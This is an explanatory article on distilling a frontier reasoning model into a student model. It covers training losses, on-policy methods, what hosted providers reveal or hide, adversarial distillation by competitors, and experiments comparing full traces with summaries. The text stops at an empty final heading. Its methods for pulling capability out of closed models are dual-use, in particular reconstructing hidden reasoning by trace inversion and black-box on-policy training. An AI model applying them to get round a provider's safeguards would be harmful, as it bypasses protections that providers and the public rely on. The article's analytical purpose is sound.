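# Distilling a frontier model's reasoning into another model

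## Distillation, reasoning traces and what an outsider can see

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student behaves more like the teacher. The student is usually smaller or weaker. Companies distil their own large models to get small ones that cost less to run. A competitor can also distil a model it does not own by sending it questions and training a student on the replies. Since 2024 the most capable models have written out long stretches of reasoning before they answer. Most companies that sell access to these models now hide the reasoning, which is good training material for other models.

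The two main questions are what a student model learns from its teacher and how much of that someone outside the company can obtain when the company shows only part of what its model writes. The student certainly gains ability, but it may also pick up habits of reasoning, turns of phrase, and preferences that nobody meant to pass on.

### Language models and their reasoning

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. To produce a reply, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until it picks a token that marks the end. The network's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

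Training starts with an enormous amount of ordinary text, which yields a model that can continue almost any passage plausibly. Later, in supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with good replies, and adjust the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each successive token of each example. Reinforcement learning, another later stage, doesn't need examples to copy. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Writing examples for supervised fine-tuning is slow and expensive when people do it, but a teacher model can write millions of them.

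Reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, are the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described a family of reasoning models that it released publicly, shows how reinforcement learning produces them. DeepSeek gave a base model questions in mathematics, coding and logic, and drew sixteen attempts at each question. Simple rules then scored each attempt on two things: whether the final answer was correct, and whether the reasoning sat between a pair of tags that set it apart from the answer. The training compared each attempt with the others in its group. If attempt $i$ scored $r_i$ and the group had $G$ attempts, its "advantage" was

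$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and the update raised the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowered that of the rest. No part of the score concerned the quality of the reasoning. Even so, the reasoning grew over the course of training to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

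DeepSeek printed part of one trace from an intermediate version of this model. The question asks for the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$, where $a > 1$. The trace begins by squaring both sides, isolates the inner root, squares again and arrives at

$$x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0.$$

A few lines later, the trace reads "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The model then returns to the original equation and squares it again. This is called backtracking. A textbook solution would leave it out because it adds nothing to the finished argument, but a student model trained on the trace learns from both the wrong turns and the recoveries. DeepSeek also reports that the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent at one point in training.

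Developers may also shape a trace for reasons other than solving the problem. The first DeepSeek model mixed English and Chinese within a single trace, so for the next one the developers added a reward for keeping to one language. The reward slightly reduced performance in their tests, but they kept it because people found the traces easier to read. A trace may also omit some of what went into the answer. Gonzales (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI had acknowledged its new model was harder to monitor through its written reasoning. If a teacher model's trace leaves out some of its reasoning, a student model trained on the full trace still learns from an incomplete account.

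### What the student learns from

According to *KDFP* (2026), Bucilă and colleagues introduced distillation in 2006 to compress large classifiers. They trained a small model, the student, on data generated by a large one, the teacher. Later methods differ mainly in how much of the teacher the student has access to.

In the richest version it sees the teacher's full probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, called these "soft targets" and explained their value with a picture of a BMW. A good image classifier gives the label "garbage truck" a tiny probability for that picture, yet one many times larger than it gives "carrot". The correct label alone carries none of this. The difficulty is that such probabilities are so close to zero that they hardly affect training, so Hinton and colleagues flattened them. A network computes a raw score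 $z_i$ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities by

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)},$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher $T$ brings the probabilities closer together, and the student then trains to match the flattened version.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test of distillation on handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained as a student to match the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20. In another experiment, every 3 was removed from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after its bias against answering "3" was corrected. The teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had evidently carried enough information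 about what a 3 looks like.

For a language model, the equivalent is a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary at every position in the text. The next version of distillation uses only the text. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) wanted a student translation model to match the teacher's distribution over whole sentences. That is impossible to compute because the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length. Instead, for each source sentence, they took the best translation they could find by searching the teacher's likely outputs, and trained the student on those translations as if people had written them.

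This throws away a great deal. On their German data the chosen translation held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. It worked anyway: a student with half as many layers, each half as wide, roughly matched the teacher and ran ten times faster. It also did better on English to German than a student that matched the teacher's full probabilities word by word, and about equally well on Thai to English. So someone who has only the teacher's text is not obviously much worse off than someone who can see inside the teacher, at least in translation. (A chatbot's reply is normally a random draw from the model's probabilities and not its single best output. Kim and Rush mention random sampling as an alternative, but found that the best output served well in practice.)

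A third approach trains the student on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, give the example of a room 11 feet by 15 whose owner already has 16 square feet of carpet. The bare answer is $(11 \times 15) - 16$. The teacher's rationale adds that area is length times width, which a small model might otherwise need many examples to learn. The researchers collected such rationales from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (weights), and used them to train much smaller T5 models. On e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a student trained with rationales on an eighth of the data beat a student trained on all of it with only the teacher's answers. On another benchmark, a T5 model with 770 million parameters outperformed PaLM after training on 80% of the available labelled data.

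Their student, however, learned the answer and the rationale as two separate outputs, selected by a prefix on the question, so in use it could give the answer without reasoning first. The training loss was the sum of a term for each output. Distillation of reasoning models today usually joins the two into one text, with the trace before the answer, so the student also writes out its reasoning when it meets a new problem. DeepSeek distilled its own large model into several smaller ones and released them alongside it. They outperformed the ordinary instruction-following versions of the same small models.

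### What providers return

Researchers call distillation "white-box" when the student's developer can read the teacher's probabilities or internal activations, and "black-box" when the developer has only text. *BRIDGE* (2025) and *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) both treat black-box distillation as the only kind an outsider can use on a proprietary model, since its owner does not release the full probabilities. *KDFP* agrees, and cites Vicuna and Alpaca, two early chatbots, as evidence that a student can learn a lot from text alone. An outside competitor is therefore normally limited to the teacher's text, which may include some of its reasoning, depending on the provider.

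Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and read its whole reasoning trace, along with the probability of each token. OpenAI has released such a model, gpt-oss, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains where developers can find the raw trace in the output. The guide adds that the models OpenAI hosts will not offer the raw trace "for the time being".

The three largest American providers have adopted much the same arrangement for their hosted models, according to their developer documentation (OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's *Gemini thinking*). The table shows what a paying customer receives besides the answer.

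| Teacher | Reasoning shown by default | Reasoning shown on request | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models (*DeepSeek-R1*, gpt-oss) | Whole trace | Whole trace | None |
| OpenAI, up to GPT-6.2 Astra | None | Summary | Yes, when OpenAI does not store the conversation |
| Anthropic, up to Claude Fable 5.2 | None on recent models | Summary | Yes |
| Google, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash | None | Summary | Yes |

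The encrypted block is a copy of the reasoning that only the provider can decode. The customer's software sends it back with the next message so that the model can continue from where it left off. The block is of no direct use to someone collecting training data. Google has kept this arrangement for later models. According to a Google Cloud page that covers models up to Gemini 3.6 Flash, these blocks are required even at the lowest reasoning setting.

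Customers can, however, read and store summaries of the reasoning. Anthropic's documentation includes one for a question asking for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. It names Euclid's algorithm, lists three divisions and gives the result, 21. It shows no hesitation or abandoned attempts, but the full trace may not have either, since the question is easy. Anthropic states that a different model from the teacher writes the summary, and that the teacher never receives it. A student trained on these summaries is therefore partly imitating the summariser. Anthropic says the summaries keep the key ideas, but the summariser has reworked whatever was distinctive in the teacher's wording.

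Customers also learn how long the hidden trace was, since they pay for it by the token. OpenAI reports the exact number of tokens with each response and says it can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. Google returns a similar count. Someone collecting training data can use these counts to find the questions on which the teacher model used the most reasoning tokens, though a student model can't learn how to solve a problem from length alone.

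Providers used to show more of their models' reasoning. According to *Differences in thinking across model versions* from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, which resells Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models that followed returned a summary. Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models show a summary unless the customer turns it off, and its first few lines are more detailed than the rest. On Opus 4.7 and later models, the customer has to ask for the summary. What a competitor could collect from a given teacher model therefore depends on when it collected the traces, and anyone who saved traces in early 2025 still had them after the provider changed its policy.

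### Permission, copying and theft

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, separates authorised from adversarial distillation in its *Issue Brief* (2026). It counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company, or when the teacher is an open model whose licence permits it. Adversarial distillation often relies on covert or indirect access and often breaks the provider's terms of use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of adversarial distillation, but calls distillation itself "a widely used and legitimate training method" and says leading laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers.

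A company distilling its own model and a competitor distilling that model can train their students in the same way, but they differ in permission and, in practice, access. The company can use anything described above, including full probabilities, internal activations and complete traces, and can generate as much text as its computers allow. The competitor works with what the service returns. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the quality of the competitor's student depends partly on how many outputs the competitor can collect and how much computing power it has for training. Besides copying the teacher's text, the competitor can use the teacher in other ways, such as having it grade the student's attempts to provide scores for reinforcement learning.

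A single request is rarely enough to identify a distiller, because legitimate users use the same techniques. A schoolteacher preparing a lesson and a company assembling a training set may both ask for a full worked solution to a hard physics problem. The Forum concedes that every method on its list has innocent uses. It objects to adversarial distillation on safety and security grounds, because the student model may acquire the teacher model's abilities without its safeguards. The companies making this argument lose business to copies, so it should be tested, but their commercial interest is hardly a reason to dismiss it.

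Stealing a model's weights is different from distilling the model. A thief who copies the weights has the teacher itself and can run it, read all of its reasoning and probabilities, and train it further. A distiller doesn't get the weights, so it must start from a model of its own, and it ends up with an approximation whose quality depends on the questions it asked the teacher. Providers can protect weights with ordinary computer security by giving very few people and machines access to them, but this doesn't prevent distillation, which needs only the replies that providers sell to customers.

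## How a student model learns from another model's traces

Training a student on a teacher's reasoning traces is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and most of the effort goes into preparing the text. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe a typical procedure in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They collected problems from mathematics competitions and programming exercises, had a small model grade the difficulty of the mathematics, and kept the hard problems. They gave these to an open-weight teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, and saved each trace with its answer. A program compared the mathematical answers with known solutions and tested the code by running it. About 12,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 programming problems passed.

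This filter checks only the answer, not the reasoning. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), people read through a teacher's traces on questions about dates and found that 28% of those with a correct answer had reached it by faulty reasoning. Students still did 5 to 11% better when trained on everything that passed the answer check than on the smaller set that people had judged sound. Having fewer examples apparently hurt the students more than training on some with faulty reasoning.

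The developer then joins each question, trace and answer into one text, with markers around the trace. The student receives the question as input, but training usually scores only its predictions for the tokens that follow. A few thousand such texts can change a model substantially. Li, Cao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 56.7% by fine-tuning it on 17,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1.

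### The training objective

Write $x$ for the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the trace and answer. Fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to make this sum as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each term is the loss on one token. It is zero if the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

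Suppose a teacher's trace contains the error "17 × 6 = 92" and continues with a full stop, the word "Wait" and a comma. For each of these tokens, the student receives the teacher's text up to that point and assigns that token a probability.

| Teacher's token | Student's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| "Wait" | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| comma | 0.8 | 0.22 |

The total is 3.22, and "Wait" accounts for more than two thirds of it. The student would probably have written something else at that point. For example, it might have given "So" a probability of 0.7 and carried the wrong product into the next line.

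The correction is also larger when the student gave the teacher's token a lower probability. For the token that the teacher wrote, the derivative of the loss with respect to its raw score (the $z$ behind its probability $p$) is $p - 1$, and for every other token it is $p$. Training therefore pushes the score of "Wait" up with a strength of 0.9 and the score of "So" down with a strength of 0.7. It pushes the comma's score up with a strength of only 0.2, because the student already gave the comma a probability of 0.8. One example barely changes the weights, but after thousands of traces in which the teacher stops to check a doubtful step, the student becomes more likely to stop and check its own.

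The numbers in the example are invented but realistic. Their average loss per token is 1.07, which is within the range that Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) report in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* They measured a 7-billion-parameter student's average loss per token on traces from six teachers, before any training on those traces, and found values from 0.55 to 1.36.

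### Bare answers and long traces

The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number below 1,000, so a student trained only on answers learns from at most a few tokens per problem. Traces are far longer, at about 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for AIME 2025 questions, according to *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026). If an answer takes three tokens and a trace takes 6,000, then 17,000 problems provide about 50,000 tokens of answers or 100 million tokens of traces.

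That doesn't mean the student learns two thousand times as much, because it can already predict many tokens of a trace, such as the second half of a copied equation. The length of a trace can also drown out the answer. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, point out that when training averages the loss over all tokens, the answer has very little weight. They computed a separate average loss over the answer tokens and trained on a mixture,

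$$L = (1 - \alpha)\, L^{\text{full}} + \alpha\, L^{\text{ans}},$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0.15 in their main experiments.

Li, Cao and colleagues damaged long traces in different ways before training on them, to find out which features the student learns from. They started with 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each damaged version of the set. For the wrong-answer version, they instead used the same number of traces that had ended in a wrong answer. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

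| Traces used for training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the student before training) | 56.7 |
| Intact | 66.3 |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, worked solution kept | 49.5 |

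A student model learns almost as much from traces that end in a wrong answer as from correct ones, but traces with their steps out of order are useless for training. The researchers conclude that the student learns the structure of the reasoning, which is the order in which a model tries something, checks it and goes back, and that the content of individual steps matters little. When they deleted the steps and left a correct worked solution, training still made the student worse than it was before, which suggests that a solution alone is much less useful for training than the search that led to it.

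The paper's title, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", makes a stronger claim, which the experiment doesn't support. Replacing every digit left the structure intact, but the student could no longer do mathematics at all. A better reading is that this student could already do the mathematics and could tolerate a lot of noise as long as some of the arithmetic made sense. Before training, it scored 84.8% on the easiest of the four benchmarks. A student without that ability might depend much more on the content. Small differences in the table also mean little, because AIME 2024, one of the four benchmarks, has only 30 problems, so one problem changes that score by 3.3 points.

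### Off-policy and on-policy distillation

During this kind of training, the student predicts each next token of a text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. If it makes a mistake in the third line that the teacher would never make, it faces a situation the training data didn't cover, and it may make a worse mistake in the fourth. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes how such errors cascade. Long traces make the problem worse because they give the student more chances to go wrong. Backtracking in the traces helps to some extent because it shows the student how to recover, but only from the teacher's mistakes.

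Researchers call training on another model's traces off-policy distillation. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the next action, and here the training text comes from a policy other than the student's. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt and the teacher grades it token by token. *On-Policy Distillation*, an explanation by Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers a model-training service, compares off-policy distillation to watching a chess grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher mark each of your own moves.

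The marks come from the teacher's probabilities. At each position in the student's attempt, both models give a distribution over the next token, $p_S$ for the student and $p_T$ for the teacher. A common measure of how far apart they are is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_v p_S(v) \log \frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Many implementations save computation by looking only at the token that the student actually wrote, for which the penalty is $\log p_S - \log p_T$. To return to the example, suppose the student has written "17 × 6 = 92." and continues with "So", to which it gave a probability of 0.7. If the teacher gives "So" only 0.05 at that point, the penalty is $\log(0.7/0.05)$, or 2.64. Had the student written "Wait", with a probability of 0.1 against the teacher's 0.6, the penalty would have been −1.79, which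 amounts to a reward. The student is now learning what to do after its own error.

In a real example from Thinking Machines, a small student model is asked how many whole ice cubes remain in a frying pan and treats the question as an arithmetic problem, without accounting for melting. The teacher gives its heaviest penalties to the tokens that begin the phrases leading to this mistake. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty, because it follows predictably from everything before it. Reinforcement learning with a score for the final answer would have shown only that the whole attempt had failed.

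Agarwal and colleagues tested on-policy training on T5 models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 million to 800 million. It improved the students 2.1 times as much as earlier distillation methods did in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic. For reasoning models, Thinking Machines cites figures from the developers of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. A student that had already gone through off-policy distillation scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. In Thinking Machines' own test, on-policy distillation raised a student's score from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 further questions. It estimates, by extrapolating a trend, that off-policy distillation would have needed about two million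 questions in all to reach 70%. In these cases, on-policy training followed ordinary fine-tuning on traces rather than replacing it.

A competitor has trouble using on-policy distillation on a closed model, because the provider would have to return the teacher's probability for every token the student wrote. The competitor can still get some of the benefit from the teacher's text alone. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the teacher's replies from the student's, and gives the student a higher reward the more its replies resemble the teacher's. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and GPT-4o as the judge, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1 on a set of chat questions, against 50.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's replies and 51.7 for the teacher itself. These were chat tasks without reasoning traces, and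 the discriminator gives one score to a whole reply, so the student loses the token-by-token feedback that makes the original method efficient. In *EvoOPD* (2026), the teacher reads the student's attempt and explains in writing what is wrong with it, and the student later has to solve problems without help.

### Why the strongest teacher need not be the best

A teacher with lower benchmark scores can produce a better student. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project to find good training data for reasoning models, compared several teachers on the same questions. DeepSeek-R1 outperformed QwQ-32B by 8% or more on three difficult benchmarks, but students trained on QwQ-32B's traces did better than students trained on DeepSeek-R1's, by 1.9% in coding and 2.6% in mathematics.

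In a much larger comparison, Yang, Lai and colleagues had eleven teachers solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems, fine-tuned five students on each teacher's traces, and repeated everything three times. The table gives average scores on four mathematics benchmarks for six of the teachers and three of the students.

| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's own score | Qwen-2.5-3B student | Qwen-2.5-7B student | Qwen-3-14B student |
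|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 91.1 | 29.6 | 47.3 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 88.3 | 22.9 | 40.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 4 billion | 87.3 | 33.3 | 51.8 | 76.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 85.2 | 33.0 | 52.0 | 77.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 8 billion | 82.5 | 34.2 | 52.0 | 74.6 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 billion | 72.7 | 18.2 | 35.2 | 54.1 |

GPT-OSS-120B is better at math than Qwen-3-8B, but its students scored 8 to 11 points lower. The students in the table and most of the good teachers are Qwen models, so sharing a model family may help. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the study also had a Llama student, which did best with traces from Qwen-3-4B-Thinking (28.2) and DeepSeek-R1 (28.1) and worse with traces from Nemotron-Super (23.7), a teacher derived from Llama.

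The researchers' explanation is that a student learns little from a trace it would nearly have written itself, where the losses are small, or from one that is completely foreign to it, where the losses are large. They therefore looked at each token's rank as well as its loss, where rank 1 is the student's most likely choice. "Wait" in the worked example has a probability of only 0.1, but it could easily be the student's second choice after "So". In that case, its rank divided by its loss is 2/2.30, or 0.87. A token with a probability of 0.0001 and a rank of 500 would give about 54. For a whole trace, the researchers divided the sum of the ranks by the sum of the losses. Students trained on traces with lower ratios tended to do better, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 across the five students. All the training problems were mathematical, so it is unclear how well the measure works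 in other subjects.

A student's size also affects whether it learns more from long or short traces. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten students of between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One set of solutions contained long traces with backtracking from QwQ-32B-Preview, and the other contained short, direct solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer scored higher after training on the short solutions. One with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 34.2, compared with 27.0 after training on the long traces. All five larger students scored higher after training on the long traces. One with 32 billion parameters scored 73.0, compared with 59.3 after training on the short solutions.

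The same researchers also compared large and small teachers that both wrote ordinary solutions, but the evidence from this comparison is weaker. The smallest students learned slightly more from a small teacher, but at 3 billion parameters students did better with the large teacher, by 0.3 points in one model family and 1.6 in the other. The result about long traces also has a weakness, because the long and short solutions came from different models and may have differed in more than length. Mixing long and short solutions was a simple way to improve results. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 when a fifth of its examples were long traces, compared with 43.4 for short solutions alone and 40.3 for long ones alone.

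On-policy distillation has the same difficulty, even though the student works from its own text. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes distilling a 7-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.5-billion-parameter student that had improved through reinforcement learning. The teacher scored slightly higher than the student, but the student fell back to roughly where it had been before the reinforcement learning. Using the student's own earlier version as the teacher had almost exactly the same effect. The 7-billion-parameter model came from the same training process as that earlier version and evidently reasoned in the same way, so the student copied its habits and lost its gains. In other experiments, teachers that had learned something new through further reinforcement learning produced much larger gains. The teacher's marks also became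 less reliable towards the end of a long attempt, which is a problem for reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

### Traces supplied as context

Fine-tuning a student on every candidate set of traces takes a lot of compute. A less demanding test is to put a trace in the student's prompt before fine-tuning and check whether the student can use it. Because the test doesn't change the student's weights, it gives evidence about what the student can follow, but only indirect evidence about what it would learn.

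*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a student can continue a correct solution, which it calls prefix recovery. The study took 1,000 checked solutions, gave a student the first 25%, 50% and 75% of each, and had it complete each prefix four times. A solution's recovery score is the share of these twelve completions that reach the right answer. The average score was 71.0% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, 85.5% for one with 1.7 billion and 91.9% for one with 4 billion. Half of the solutions were "fragile", because the smallest student had rarely solved the problem. On these, the score rose from 48.0% for the smallest student to 84.8% for the largest. A correct solution that one student continues easily can therefore be of little use to another.

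They also trained students, and recovery and training results rose and fell together. Matching the full probabilities of a somewhat larger teacher raised the smallest student's score by 4.3 points on competition mathematics problems and by 3.7 points on a coding test, which is only six of its 164 problems. The 4-billion-parameter student, which could already continue nearly all the solutions, gained nothing in mathematics and 1.8 points in coding. All the models were from one family, each training run used a single random seed, and no text was longer than 1,024 tokens, far shorter than the traces of current reasoning models. Part of the rise on fragile solutions also comes from how they were selected. The researchers chose them because the smallest student failed on them, so a different model would probably do better on them even if it were no more capable.

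Stronger teachers' reasoning traces may be getting harder for student models to follow. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning text they elicited from closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as a stand-in for the hidden traces. Astra's text was the most compressed and omitted routine steps. They removed the final answer from each text and gave the rest to other models, which had to solve the same competition problem without doing their own reasoning. All the readers made good use of the traces from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. With Astra's traces, strong readers came close to Astra's accuracy, but weaker ones fell short, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano furthest behind. Readers sometimes gave a wrong answer even when the trace contained the correct one.

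The weaker readers still did much better with Astra's traces than without any. Ability wasn't the only factor, because GPT-5.4 Nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are about equally good at these problems on their own but differed in how much they recovered. Luo and colleagues suggest that compression may help explain why strong teachers sometimes produce poor students, but say they didn't test this by fine-tuning. The traces also differed in correctness and style, so the experiment doesn't isolate compression. Luo and colleagues propose testing its effect directly by writing the missing steps back into Astra's traces and seeing whether the weaker readers catch up.

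### Rewriting traces to suit the student

If a trace's usefulness depends on which model is learning from it, a developer can keep a strong teacher's answers and change the reasoning to suit the student. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) fine-tuned two students from Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 5,000 examples of coding work by Claude Fable 5. One trained on the original reasoning, and the other trained on the same questions and answers with new reasoning in the style of the Qwen family. Wang produced the new reasoning through a form of trace inversion, training a generator on Qwen conversations to fill in the missing trace from the question and answer. A second model acted as a critic, identifying generated traces until they passed for real ones.

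The student scored higher on two coding tests when trained on the rewritten traces, with 68.3% against 64.6% on HumanEval+ and 59.5% against 52.4% on MBPP+. Wang suspects that the student learns more easily from a familiar style. If this holds up, a competitor who has only a teacher's answers might lose little by not having its traces.

The evidence for that is thin, however. Wang trained each student only once, and the one trained on Fable 5's reasoning was erratic. Its HumanEval+ score was 66.5% partway through training, then 33.5%, then 64.6% at the end. At the first of these checkpoints it was ten points ahead of the student trained on reconstructed traces. That student's lead on MBPP+ is more convincing because it held at all five checkpoints. Wang also promotes an API that supplies such traces, and so has an interest in the result. Wang took the original reasoning from a public dataset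 and treats it as Fable 5's full trace, but Anthropic's service normally returns only a summary. If the dataset contains summaries, the experiment shows only that a reconstructed trace is better than a summary, which is much less surprising.

Family style alone can't be enough. Wang trained another student on the reasoning and answers of Qwen3.8-Max, which match the family style as closely as text can, and the student scored only 47.0% on HumanEval+ and 24.6% on MBPP+. The answers also differed, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of style, but it fits the view that a trace must also contain something the student doesn't already know.

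Li, Shi and colleagues found the same thing when they started from the most familiar traces possible, the student's own attempts. The questions required combining facts from several supplied documents. For each question, the student, Qwen3-8B, wrote four attempts, and a second model edited the best one against the documents, using the correct answer if the attempt had failed. The researchers then kept the candidate that made an untrained copy of the student most confident of the correct answer. Training on unedited correct attempts gave 42.6% on the benchmark that supplied the questions and 52.1% on a similar one. Training on the edited versions gave 58.4% and 68.6%. Part of the gain may come from the repaired attempts, which added questions the student had originally got wrong.

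## How much capability comes across from traces, summaries and answers

DeepSeek released six distilled models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, alongside R1 in January 2025. According to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026), DeepSeek used R1 to produce around 800,000 examples, filtered them for correctness and readability, and fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on them without reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, R1 scored 79.8%, its 32-billion-parameter student 72.6% and its 7-billion-parameter Qwen student 55.5%. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning without a teacher on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 47.0%.

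Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) then showed in *s1* that a student may need very little data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions chosen from a pool of 59,000, with traces from a Google model whose reasoning customers could still read at the time. The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers added the word "Wait" to its reasoning to keep it from stopping early. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3%. The last three scores differ by one or two problems out of 30, so they are practically the same. All these numbers are rough, since Li, Cao and colleagues' score for the same model before fine-tuning was ten points lower.

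Later student models have surpassed these scores. OpenThinker3-7B, trained on 1.2 million examples, scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 38.0% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. But none of these results shows how much the trace itself contributes. Measuring that requires an experiment that keeps the teacher and student the same and changes only the text passed from one to the other.

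### Full traces against summaries

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports one such comparison. Starting from a pretrained Claude model, Anthropic trained one student on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of that reasoning. It tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects in which a model has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. The student trained on full traces scored 80.4%, and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

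The gap of 8.6 points is 43 problems. If the two scores were independent samples, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.7 points, so the gap probably isn't due to a lucky choice of problems. This doesn't account for differences between training runs, which can be large, as with Wang's erratic student.

Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8* gives the teacher's own score as 88.6%. The student with full traces therefore fell about 8 points short of its teacher, and the student with summaries about 17 points short. (The comparison with the teacher is loose, because scores on this test also depend on the software that runs the model.)

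Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave up on the benchmark because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A score of 80% is therefore weak evidence of how well the student programs. The gap between the two students' scores is more informative because both started from the same pretrained model and had seen the same problems. Problems that both can solve from memory don't add to the gap, and neither do problems whose tests reject every correct solution, so these faults probably make the gap smaller than the real difference in ability. They could also widen it if long reasoning helps a model recall a fix it has seen before.

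The two scores don't show how much the summaries contributed. A coding model's visible work includes the code it wrote, which gives a student far more to learn from than the single integer that answers an AIME problem. A third student trained on the visible work alone might have scored nearly as well as the one trained with summaries, or much worse. The teacher and student were also both Claude models. A competitor's student would have different pretraining, and how well the teacher and student match affects the result.

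Anthropic has an interest in this result because it hides its models' reasoning, and a large gap makes that look worthwhile. It published the result in a post about its defences. But in the same experiment, a student trained on summaries did fairly well, and Anthropic still gives summaries to customers on request.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reached the same conclusion a month later. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes the experiment: students learned coding and defensive security work, and those given exact traces outperformed those given high-level summaries. O'Shei doesn't report by how much, so the result can't be compared with Anthropic's 8.6 points. OpenAI has the same interest in the result as Anthropic. Its experiment adds a second teacher and a later stage of training, since the gap remained after the fine-tuned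 students went through light reinforcement learning.

### Compressed traces and bare answers

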